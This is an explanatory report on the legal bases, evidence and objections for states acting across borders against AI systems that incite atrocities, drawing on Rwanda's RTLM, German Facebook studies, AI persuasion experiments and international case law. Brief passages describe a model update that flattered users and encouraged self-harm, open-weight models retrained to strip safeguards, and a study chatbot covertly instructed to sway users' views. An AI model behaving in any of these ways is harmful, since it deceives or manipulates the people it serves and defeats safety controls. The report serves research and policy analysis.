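# Acting Across Borders Against AI Systems That Incite Atrocities: Legal Bases, Precedents and Objections

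## What does it mean to act against an AI system in another country?

Acting against an AI system in another country means stopping, restricting or changing a service that runs outside one's own territory. Courts and regulators already try this with foreign websites over privacy, defamation and copyright. The stakes are higher when the service produces or spreads calls to violence in a place where people fear mass killing. The people at risk may live in one state, the computers may be in a second, and the government that wants to intervene may be that of a third.

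The question of whether to act against incitement in another country predates AI. In 1994 a Rwandan radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, broadcast calls to kill Tutsi during the genocide, and diplomats and lawyers have argued ever since over whether outsiders should have silenced it. UN officials now worry about AI's role in hate speech. UNHCR (2026), the UN refugee agency, warned in July 2026 that AI was intensifying the risks to refugees from hate speech and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). In September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a conference in New York that hate speech was "weaponising new technologies", including AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for action as hate speech spreads across new platforms online* (2026). These warnings provide little evidence about what any particular AI system has done.

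### Atrocity crimes and their warning signs

Atrocity crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Genocide means killing, or certain other acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture or deportation when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict. United Nations usage adds ethnic cleansing, which international law does not define as a separate crime. The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) is the 2005 political commitment by UN members to protect populations from atrocity crimes. Guterres uses the same four categories in his latest report on R2P, the United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), and notes that ethnic cleansing regularly amounts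 to one of the other three.

Atrocity risk is the likelihood that atrocity crimes will happen in a given place. The UN's standard tool for judging it is the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, which its Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect published in 2014. It lists fourteen risk factors, each with concrete indicators. Eight apply to all atrocity crimes: armed conflict or other instability; a record of serious violations; weak state structures; motives or incentives; the capacity to commit the crimes; the absence of mitigating factors, such as a free press; enabling circumstances or preparatory action; and triggering factors. The other six apply to particular crimes, such as signs of an intent to destroy a group (genocide) or of a plan to attack civilians (crimes against humanity).

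Analysts assessing the risk of atrocities treat a rise in inflammatory rhetoric or propaganda against a group as a sign of preparation, and acts of incitement as a possible trigger, like a coup or an election. The risk grows with the number of factors present, but analysts do not calculate a score, and hate speech alone is not conclusive.

The setting therefore matters a great deal. The same chatbot abuse that is offensive in a stable country may be dangerous in one where militias have weapons and a grievance. Any case for intervening needs evidence about both the country and the AI system, and the Framework offers little help with the second. Guterres still recommended it in 2026, but the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, in *The Relationship between Digital Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2024), pointed out that it lacks a perspective on new technology. It gives analysts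 no indicator for weighing ten thousand synthetic accounts against ten real preachers.

### Three roles for AI

A person may use a model as a tool for incitement, deciding on the message, having the model produce the text, pictures, voices or video, and publishing the result. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes several campaigns that appear to fit this pattern: artificial news presenters who pushed government propaganda in Venezuela across hundreds of videos, avatars who posed as pan-Africanists to praise the new military government in Burkina Faso, and videos with computer-generated voices about France's military presence in Mali in 2022. All of this is propaganda, but as Just Security recounts it, none of it called for killing anyone. The cases are better evidence that a small team can now flood a country's channels with convincing video for a fraction of what a studio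 would charge.

Automated accounts, or agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision), may spread incitement that someone else wrote. They post it, repeat it and reply to one another, which makes a few authors look like many. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect cites the European Union's finding that artificial networks spread disinformation about Russia's war in Ukraine. In such a network, it hardly matters whether a model wrote the words or which model did.

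A chatbot may also produce incitement itself, even for users who did not ask for it. A milder fault of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Encouraging users to harm themselves is very different from urging them to attack their neighbours, but the mechanism would be the same. A single change by the provider, the company that runs the model as a service, alters what all its users receive.

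The remedies differ accordingly. Closing a propagandist's account takes away one tool and leaves him with everything he has already made. A social media company can remove a network of fake accounts without touching any model. When a chatbot generates the incitement in private conversations, there may be no post for a platform to delete, and the repair falls to whoever runs the model or the application. (Whether the output counts as incitement in law is a separate question, which turns on intent and context as well as on the words.)

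### The chain from model to reader

A developer trains a model, producing a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone hosts the model by loading the weights onto servers and running them. Someone, perhaps the same firm, builds an application around the model by adding a chat window, instructions and filters. The output then reaches readers directly or through a distribution platform such as a social network.

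One company may hold several of these positions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, model provider and chatbot deployer. A complaint about ChatGPT can therefore go to OpenAI alone. A small app that rents its model from one company and its servers from another is closer to the situation described in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), where no single entity controls the whole chain.

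| Link | Who holds it | How the holder can interrupt it | Whose territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The lab that trains the model | Correct the model; hold back new versions | State where the lab has its seat |
| Weights | The developer alone, or anyone with a copy | Keep them private; take down public downloads | Wherever copies sit |
| Hosting | Cloud company, data-centre operator or private owner | Suspend the customer; switch off the machine | State where the hardware stands; the operator's home state also has a claim |
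| Application | The firm that offers the chatbot or app | Filter output, ban users, refuse service in one territory | State where the firm has its seat |
| Distribution platform | Social network, messaging service or app store | Remove posts, accounts or listings | The platform's home state, and states where it has staff or assets |
| Reader's connection | Local internet providers | Block the site or app | State where the reader lives |

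Suppose a company with its seat in state A rents servers in state B, and its chatbot urges users in state C to drive out a minority. C is the affected state, where the population at risk lives. A and B are both host states, meaning states where the AI system runs or its provider has its seat. The acting state or body is the one that takes measures from outside, which could be a fourth government, a regional organisation such as the African Union, or the UN Security Council. C can also act for itself, unless its own government is behind the violence.

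Cloud marketplaces mostly make intervention easier. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that when a business reaches a model through another company's deployment platform, the platform adds a layer of monitoring that the model's provider cannot disable. The provider and the platform company can then each stop the service, and they may be under different governments.

The location of a data centre does not settle who can give it orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the investment, which the study uses as a proxy for computing power. Washington can therefore put pressure on American operators abroad as well as on data centres at home, where a market estimate in the study places 54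 per cent of world capacity. The 48 per cent figure is rough because it includes planned projects and the team could identify no operator for 53 per cent of the sample. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim differs from control, since the state where the building stands, the operator's home state and the users' state may all assert authority, and the result depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and the company's cooperation.

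Affected states will often be poorly placed to shut down an AI system themselves. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) with AI chips, in only 33 countries. A state with such hardware on its territory can use it to govern AI, a possibility that Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call "compute governance" and examine in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A state without such hardware has none to switch off and must ask someone else to act.

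### Hosted services and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on computers that the provider owns or rents, and every request and answer passes through them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the provider can therefore monitor use, limit the number of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. OpenAI replaced a faulty GPT-4o update with an earlier version. A provider can also geo-block a model, making it unavailable in one territory only.

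An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has made public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. None of those levers works on a downloaded copy, which runs without contacting the developer, who may not know it exists. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. Hugging Face can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

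Safeguards also hold up poorly in open-weight models. A user with the weights can leave out any separate filter, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Licences offer little practical protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models in breach of Meta's terms. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints so that investigators can trace a modified model to its source, but these are harder to sustain once the weights are public, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

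A public chatbot can be cut off even if it runs on an open-weight model. It still needs a server and an internet address, and often an app-store listing, and the owner of any of these can withdraw it. The operator can then start again elsewhere with the same model file. Someone who runs the model on a laptop and prints leaflets doesn't need these services, so can't be cut off in this way.

### Measures, from mildest to most severe

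Information intervention means outside action to stop, counter or replace media that incite mass violence. An outside body can counter such media without acting on the AI system, for example by broadcasting reliable news or answering rumours. The seven measures below target the system itself. Their order roughly reflects how far each one overrides the will of the provider and the host state. This order does not reliably predict how effective a measure will be, since a letter to a willing provider can end a hosted service everywhere, while an air strike stops only what was running in the building it hits.

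1. Notice to the provider. A government, a UN office or a charity tells the company what its service is producing and where. The provider may close accounts, tighten filters, geo-block the affected state or withdraw the model. Everything depends on its willingness, and the developer of an open-weight model can do little beyond correcting the next version.

2. Request to the host state. The acting state asks the government with authority over the provider or the servers to use its own law. That government can compel where a foreign one can only ask, so a successful request stops a hosted service at its source. The host state may refuse, lack a suitable law, or be sponsoring the incitement itself.

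3. Blocking at home. A state orders internet providers and app stores on its own territory to cut off access. This stops most local users, though not those who disguise their location. If a third state does it, readers in the affected state gain nothing. The affected state can reach the right readers, but its government may prefer something much broader. Ethiopia's effectively cut off the internet for six million people for two and a half years after war broke out in the north in 2020, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect records, and the lack of connectivity made the violence harder to document.

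4. An order with effect abroad. A court or regulator in the acting state orders the provider to remove output, or suspend the service, in the affected state or worldwide. Such an order can stop a hosted service without the host state's help if the provider has staff, money or customers within the acting state's reach. A provider with nothing there can ignore it, because a state may not ordinarily send its officials to enforce its law on foreign soil.

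5. Sanctions. The acting state or body freezes the provider's assets, forbids its own companies to deal with the provider, or restricts exports of chips and computing services. Outsiders have already limited access to computing in this way, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes. Sanctions can cut off payments, rented servers and app stores. They leave the provider with the hardware and weights that it already has. Guterres, in the United Nations report on R2P, adds that sanctions should take account of their effect on humanitarian relief, and aid agencies may well rent from the same cloud.

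6. A disabling cyber operation. A state agency disrupts the servers or accounts from afar, without the host state's consent. The service stops for as long as the machines are down. Its operator can restore it from a backup or move it, and other customers of the same data centre may lose their services too.

7. Physical force. The acting state, alone or in a coalition, seizes or destroys the data centre or its power supply. This stops everything that the site runs, including services with no connection to the incitement, and it can kill the people who work there. An open-weight model survives on every other machine that holds a copy.

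## Does inciting speech cause mass violence, and what does AI add?

All seven measures, from the letter to the air strike, rest on the premise that fewer people would die if the speech stopped. Evidence that hate speech came before a massacre does not establish this, because leaders who plan mass killing usually put out propaganda too, and the two would appear together even if the propaganda changed nobody's behaviour. An acting state needs to know how much violence there would have been without the speech. Researchers have credible estimates of that for very few cases, and Rwanda is the one they have argued over most.

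### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993 and soon became Rwanda's most popular station. After Hutu extremists took power in April 1994, it was in effect the voice of the new government. Its broadcasts called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made it clear that nobody would be punished for killing them. By late July, at least 500,000 Tutsi had been killed.

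A simple comparison between places that could hear RTLM and places that could not would mislead, because the founders probably put their transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, found a way round this in the landscape. FM radio travels more or less in straight lines, so a hill can cut off one village and leave the next with a clear signal, for reasons unrelated to what either village thought of the Tutsi. With engineers' software and a digital terrain map, he predicted what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. His measure of participation was the number of people whom local genocide courts later prosecuted in each village. He then compared villages within the same commune, the next administrative level up:

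log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect + error

Here h is the number of people on trial for violence in a village, r is the share of the village with reception, and the controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter. The coefficient β measures how participation changes as reception goes from none to full. The estimate was roughly 0.5, which means 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions under full coverage than under none.

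Most villages were far from fully covered, so the national effect is smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 9.9 per cent of all participation to the broadcasts, or about 51,000 people. The estimated share is 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for violence by ordinary civilians. Much of the militia effect occurred in places that could not hear the station but had neighbours within ten kilometres who could. These spillovers explain about 16,000 of the 22,000 additional militia participants.

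Reception of the state station Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, had no significant effect on violence. That makes it unlikely that RTLM's apparent effect was due to some other feature of villages with good reception, such as better access to news about the trials. A household survey from 1999 and 2000, which did not depend on the courts, also showed more deaths among the children of women in villages that RTLM reached.

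The estimate is of participants, and converting it into deaths requires another assumption. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. He also concedes in a footnote that his calculation ignores how Rwanda's leaders would have reacted to a shutdown. They might have moved the presenters to the state station or sent more organisers into the hills. This is a serious gap in any argument for intervention that uses the figure, because an intervention would provoke such a reaction.

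Perpetrators themselves gave radio a much smaller role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports on a 2002 survey of 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. Of the 176 who answered a direct question about whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent said no. None named it as his main reason. They described men coming to the house, the bar or the market to recruit them face to face. The recruiters were usually a local official or a group that was already violent.

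The timing also fits the popular account poorly. Most of the killing happened before early May 1994, but most of the virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. The UN tribunal that tried RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which the station named a person or place and an attack followed. Straus points out that even twenty times as many would be a small share of the attacks. But the recordings are incomplete. Only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed definitely come from the first month, so worse broadcasts from that month may not have survived.

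The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully deny that radio led him to kill, even if the neighbour had acted on what he heard on RTLM. Such spillovers make up most of the militia effect. Straus also found that the minority who did blame radio had committed more violence and were more often leaders, although he cautions that the most violent men may have sought the station out. The evidence conflicts more sharply on how far RTLM's signal reached. Straus cites trial testimony that the stronger transmitter was in Kigali, the capital, and a weaker one was on Mount Muhe in the west. The official data behind the village study put the main transmitter on Mount Muhe, with ten times the power of the one in Kigali, so the study's map of reception is badly wrong if the testimony is right.

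*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) raises a different objection to the reception measure. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, argues that reception is a poor guide to listening because people carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told others what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception data helped the model predict violence in villages that had not been used to fit it. Given two villages at random, the model picked the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent without, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

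This is less damaging than it looks, because a cause responsible for a tenth of participation may add almost nothing to a prediction that local conditions dominate, and Danning accepts that prediction and causation differ. His point about listening habits may even imply a larger effect. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, a comparison between villages understates their effect. He also reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant association when she compared whole communes. But comparing communes loses the near-random differences in reception between neighbouring villages. It also reintroduces the problem that coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived.

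So a tenth is a reasonable central estimate, with a wide margin of error. Silencing RTLM, which the United States declined to do in 1994, would probably not have prevented most of the genocide, but it might have kept tens of thousands of people from joining in.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Over a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) looked for a link with Facebook by matching 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson and assault, against Facebook activity in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They measured hostility by the weekly number of posts mentioning refugees on the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They measured exposure by the share of each municipality's population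 that was active on that page.

Attacks on refugees rose most in places with many users of the AfD's Facebook page and in weeks with many posts there about refugees, which is consistent with Facebook helping to turn hostility into violence. Between a quiet week and a heated one, attacks rose more in a town with one standard deviation more AfD users per head than another (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between places). The extra rise equalled 35 per cent of the average attack rate. Posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union had no significant link with attacks on refugees.

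That pattern alone could mean only that some towns are more hostile than others. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined internet and Facebook outages. When the internet fails in one town, residents see much less of Facebook, but local attitudes and national hostility don't change. During 313 severe local outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared, and attacks were about 70 per cent below average. During eight outages of Facebook itself, which left the rest of the internet working, attacks were about 40 per cent below average.

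The 70 per cent figure deserves little weight. At the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks, so the estimate depends on very few incidents. In a test with 500 sets of imaginary outages, 97 per cent gave a weaker result than the real ones, which makes pure chance unlikely. The figures also come from a draft. The journal version, Müller and Schwarz (2021), keeps the outage design but has different effect sizes, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than any percentage.

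An outage is a crude test of intervention because it removes all content, not just hateful posts. A German law offers a closer test. The Network Enforcement Act, in force from January 2018, threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that tweets about refugees by AfD followers became less toxic afterwards than similar tweets by followers of other parties. Anti-refugee incidents also fell more in places with more AfD followers on Facebook, by 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in followers. Before the law, incidents had followed the same trend in places with more and fewer AfD followers, and crimes such as theft and drug offences showed no significant drop after it. These findings directly support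 the premise that removing hateful content can reduce violence, though the effect is modest.

Germany had working courts and police, however, and two-thirds of the incidents in the outage study were damage to property. The findings about who responds probably do carry over. Müller and Schwarz think Facebook pushes some people who are already close to violence into acting, rather than creating attacks "out of thin air". *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) found that known repeat offenders, acting alone, committed most of the hate crimes that followed far-right protests. Press coverage and social networks then spread the violence to towns where nobody had protested. Similarly, Danning cites research finding that antisemitic Nazi radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had deep roots and reduced them where it had been weak.

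### What the AI persuasion experiments measured

Nobody has measured the effect of AI-generated speech on violence, the way these studies did for radio and Facebook. Researchers have instead tested how well models persuade people, nearly always about ordinary politics.

AI models are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had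 beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' persuasiveness.

In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can present, which suggests that limiting output could make a chatbot less persuasive without changing the positions it argues for.

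Other experiments have also found effects that are large by the standards of political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

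In all of these studies, the participants had agreed to have a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. An experiment that puts people in front of a chatbot guarantees the first step, but outside the laboratory a propagandist has to attract an audience.

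One way round that difficulty is to hide the argument inside a service people already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried this on 3,160 people. After four weeks with an ordinary chatbot, some participants spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much.

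This is mildly reassuring for a state worried about a foreign chatbot. Harmful messages slipped into conversations about other subjects appear to have only a weak effect, at least on this topic and over eight weeks. Open agitation works far better, but outsiders can see it, record it and complain about it.

### From changing an opinion to killing a neighbour

Moving a slider from 40 to 50 requires no risk or sacrifice, but joining a massacre can get a person hurt, takes him away from his work, and means overcoming the aversion most people have to harming their neighbours. Besides arguing that Tutsi were dangerous, RTLM's broadcasts changed what listeners stood to gain or lose by telling them that nobody would punish killers, that they could take the victims' property, and that a Hutu who refused to join in would count as an accomplice of the enemy. The last threat was real, because militias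 and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. The perpetrators Straus surveyed gave reasons that fit this, including intimidation, obedience, fear of the advancing rebels, revenge and loot.

A chatbot can make the argument about danger, probably better than a radio presenter could, but it cannot make refusal dangerous or credibly promise impunity unless armed people back it. The persuasion figures therefore do not transfer to mass violence. Of these experiments, the one that came closest to testing whether people would make a sacrifice measured real donations to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. But giving to a children's charity asks little of the donor and is widely approved of.

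Private conversation may also be poorly suited to inciting collective violence. In Rwanda, militia violence jumped once a large share of a village could hear RTLM, but did not rise with small increases in coverage. The estimates at high coverage have wide margins of error. One explanation is that people join an attack when they expect others to join, and listeners to a broadcast know that their neighbours have heard it too. People who see a synthetic video in a village's group chat also know that their neighbours have received it, but someone talking alone to a chatbot has no such signal.

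Average effects may understate the danger, because mass killing does not require the average person to change his mind. RTLM seems to have worked largely through a small number of organisers who recruited everyone else, and an experiment that reports a mean shift of a few points shows very little about the most receptive person in a thousand. Models can also reverse people's views as well as harden them. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans. Researchers could not get ethical approval to test whether the same holds for incitement.

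RTLM's methods suggest where AI might add most to incitement. The station drew its authority from its open ties to those in power, and its most common inflammatory material was reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels. A propagandist today can clone a commander's voice to issue an order he never gave, or produce footage of a massacre that never happened. The order would give apparent permission for violence and the footage would give a reason for fear, neither of which clever argument supplies. This is an inference from how RTLM worked, and nobody has measured the effect.

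### AI-made propaganda in conflicts

Most of the evidence on AI-made propaganda in countries at war documents what was produced rather than its effects. The campaigns that Just Security described in Burkina Faso and Mali show that AI tools are in use in the Sahel, a region with active armed conflicts, but none of those campaigns called for killing. The evidence most often cited for online incitement to mass violence comes from Myanmar and concerns Facebook posts that people wrote before generative models were in wide use.

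Counts of such synthetic material do not show how many people saw it, and view counts are little more informative when automated accounts generate some of the views. Even an accurate audience figure does not show whether any viewers committed violence, or whether they would have done so anyway. The German study could address this problem only because it was able to compare exposure in particular places with dated attacks, and then examine what happened when the exposure stopped.

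No published study appears to have linked AI-made content to an atrocity crime in the Sahel, Sudan, Ethiopia, Myanmar, India or anywhere else. This is weak evidence of safety, because such links take a long time to establish. The estimate for RTLM appeared twenty years after the genocide and depended on court records that did not exist until the 2000s. AI providers could help researchers work faster. If a company geo-blocks its model in one region but not in the next, researchers can compare the two as they would in an internet outage, provided that the company keeps its usage logs and shares them.

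A state deciding whether to act during a crisis will have none of this and will have to judge from the circumstances. The Rwandan findings offer some guidance on which ones matter. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where primary schooling was one standard deviation higher, perhaps because people who could read could check it against newspapers. Its effect on violence by civilians was stronger where Tutsi were a smaller minority. A chatbot or synthetic channel is therefore more alarming if its audience has no other source of news, if armed groups follow it, and if it names people or claims official backing. It is a poor target if the same orders already go out by army radio, since cutting it off would remove only one of several channels.

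The choice of countermeasure matters too, because communication also protects people. Danning notes that studies have associated mobile phone coverage with more collective violence in Africa, but with fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq. A government that shuts down a whole network to stop one chatbot may stop more warnings than attacks.

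## When does AI output count as incitement under international law?

Direct and public incitement to genocide is the only kind of incitement that international law makes a crime in its own right, punishable even if no genocide follows. Human rights law requires states to prohibit a wider category of hateful speech, but such speech is not in itself an international crime. Much of the rhetoric that alarms analysts of atrocity risk falls only into this wider category or into neither. AI adds a further difficulty, because there may be nobody who meant what a model wrote.

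### The crime of direct and public incitement to genocide

Article III(c) of the 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), repeats the crime in Article 25(3)(e). Neither treaty defines "direct" or "public", so judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda interpreted them, beginning with the trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, mayor of the commune of Taba.

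On 19 April 1994, Akayesu spoke to more than a hundred people who had gathered around the body of a young militiaman. He urged them to unite and eliminate the accomplices of the Inkotanyi, a name for the Tutsi-led rebels. The tribunal concluded that the crowd understood "accomplices" to mean Tutsi in general, and that he knew they would. It convicted him of incitement as well as genocide in 1998.

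To count as direct, a statement must specifically provoke others to commit genocide; a vague suggestion is not enough. The Akayesu judges read the words as the audience would have, in light of its language and culture, so a coded call can be direct. To count as public, a statement must reach either a number of people in a public place or the general public through mass media. The speaker must intend to provoke genocide and must also personally want to destroy the targeted group, in whole or in part. Incitement is a crime even if no genocide follows. The judges found that Akayesu's speech led to killings in Taba, but they would have convicted him of incitement without that finding.

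In 2007, the same tribunal's appeals judges held that hate speech may precede or accompany incitement to genocide but is not itself that crime. The case concerned Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of RTLM, and two other media figures. The judges found that RTLM's broadcasts had incited ethnic hatred between January and 6 April 1994, when the president's plane was shot down and the genocide began, but that direct incitement to genocide had been proved only for some broadcasts after that date. Under this ruling, a regulator who wanted to close the station in March 1994 could not have relied on the crime of incitement to genocide.

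The requirement that incitement be public could exclude much of what a chatbot produces. In 2010 the appeals judges overturned convictions of Callixte Kalimanzira, a Rwandan official, for incitement at roadblocks, because he had addressed only the people manning them. A conversation between one user and a chatbot looks at least as private. It could be argued that the output is public because the provider offers the service to everyone, and a fault that makes it repeat the same call to a million users has the reach of a broadcast. No international court has decided the point. The Kalimanzira ruling favours treating these conversations as private, since it depended on who received the message, and each user receives only their own conversation.

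### Calls for crimes against humanity and war crimes

No equivalent crime of incitement exists for the other atrocity crimes. If a propagandist publicly urges militias to burn a minority's villages or shoot prisoners, and nobody does so or tries to, he has committed no separate crime under the Rome Statute. Article 25(3)(b) covers soliciting or inducing a crime only if the crime "in fact occurs or is attempted". The UN tribunals called a similar form of liability instigation, and required proof that the words had substantially contributed to a crime someone else then committed.

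Prosecutors have met that requirement. In May 1992 the Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj gave a speech in the village of Hrtkovci calling for the expulsion of its Croats, many of whom then left under pressure. In 2018 appeals judges found that the speech had contributed substantially to deportation and persecution, and convicted him of instigating both. But the ruling came 26 years after the speech, and witnesses could describe what happened after it.

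Persecution, a crime against humanity, means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Julius Streicher of persecution because his newspaper called for the extermination of Jews while the Nazis were killing them. The appeals judges in Nahimana accepted that hate speech could form part of a persecution when it accompanied a wider campaign of violence, but left open whether speech alone could amount to persecution. The charge therefore fits propaganda spread during an attack on civilians much better than propaganda spread before one.

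This gap matters for AI because the calls an AI system is most likely to make are for expulsion. A message that urges people to drive a minority out of a district is a call for deportation or forcible transfer. It becomes a call for genocide only if the audience would understand it as a call to destroy the group. A state that wants to act before anyone is hurt may therefore find that no international crime has yet been committed.

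### What human rights law lets states restrict

A state can restrict a service even if no crime has been committed. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". This right belongs to a chatbot's users, not to the model, so cutting off a foreign chatbot restricts their freedom even if no human wrote its answers.

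Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression that pass a three-part test. The restriction must be set out in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must serve one of the listed aims, such as protecting the rights of others or public order. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a government should not block a whole service if filtering certain outputs would be enough. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, holds that these prohibitions must also pass the three-part test.

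The United States, where several of the largest AI providers are based, ratified the Covenant on the condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech protected by its constitution. Its courts protect advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A request to the US government that relies on Article 20 may therefore fail even when the affected state is right that the content is incitement.

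In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on six factors for deciding when hateful speech is serious enough for criminal punishment. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action was written with human speakers in mind, but most of it also applies to AI output.

| Rabat factor | What to examine | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Conflict, past violence, the state of the media | Nothing: this depends on the country |
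| Speaker | Authority over the audience | A chatbot holds no office, but a cloned voice borrows the authority of someone who does |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness and negligence are not enough | Possibly nobody did |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | A model can give each reader a different version |
| Extent | Reach, repetition, whether the speech was public | Automated accounts inflate the figures; private chats leave no public trace |
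| Likelihood | How probable and how imminent harm to the group is | Experiments on AI persuasion say little about violence |

A machine-written text can score high on five of these factors without any evidence of intent. Rabat requires all six for a criminal penalty, so such a text cannot justify one. The Plan separately recognises speech that does not merit prosecution but may justify civil or administrative measures. Ordering a provider to correct a malfunctioning model is such a measure, provided the order passes the three-part test, which does not require that anyone meant harm.

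### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on Myanmar's use of social media against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country that the state was destroying. The Gambia, in West Africa, brought the case in 2019 although none of the harm had fallen on it. It was the first non-injured state to bring a case under the Genocide Convention, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

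In August 2017, after insurgents attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations. The Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the violence wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time the Court has held a state responsible for it. They also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, punish those responsible or pass the laws the Convention requires.

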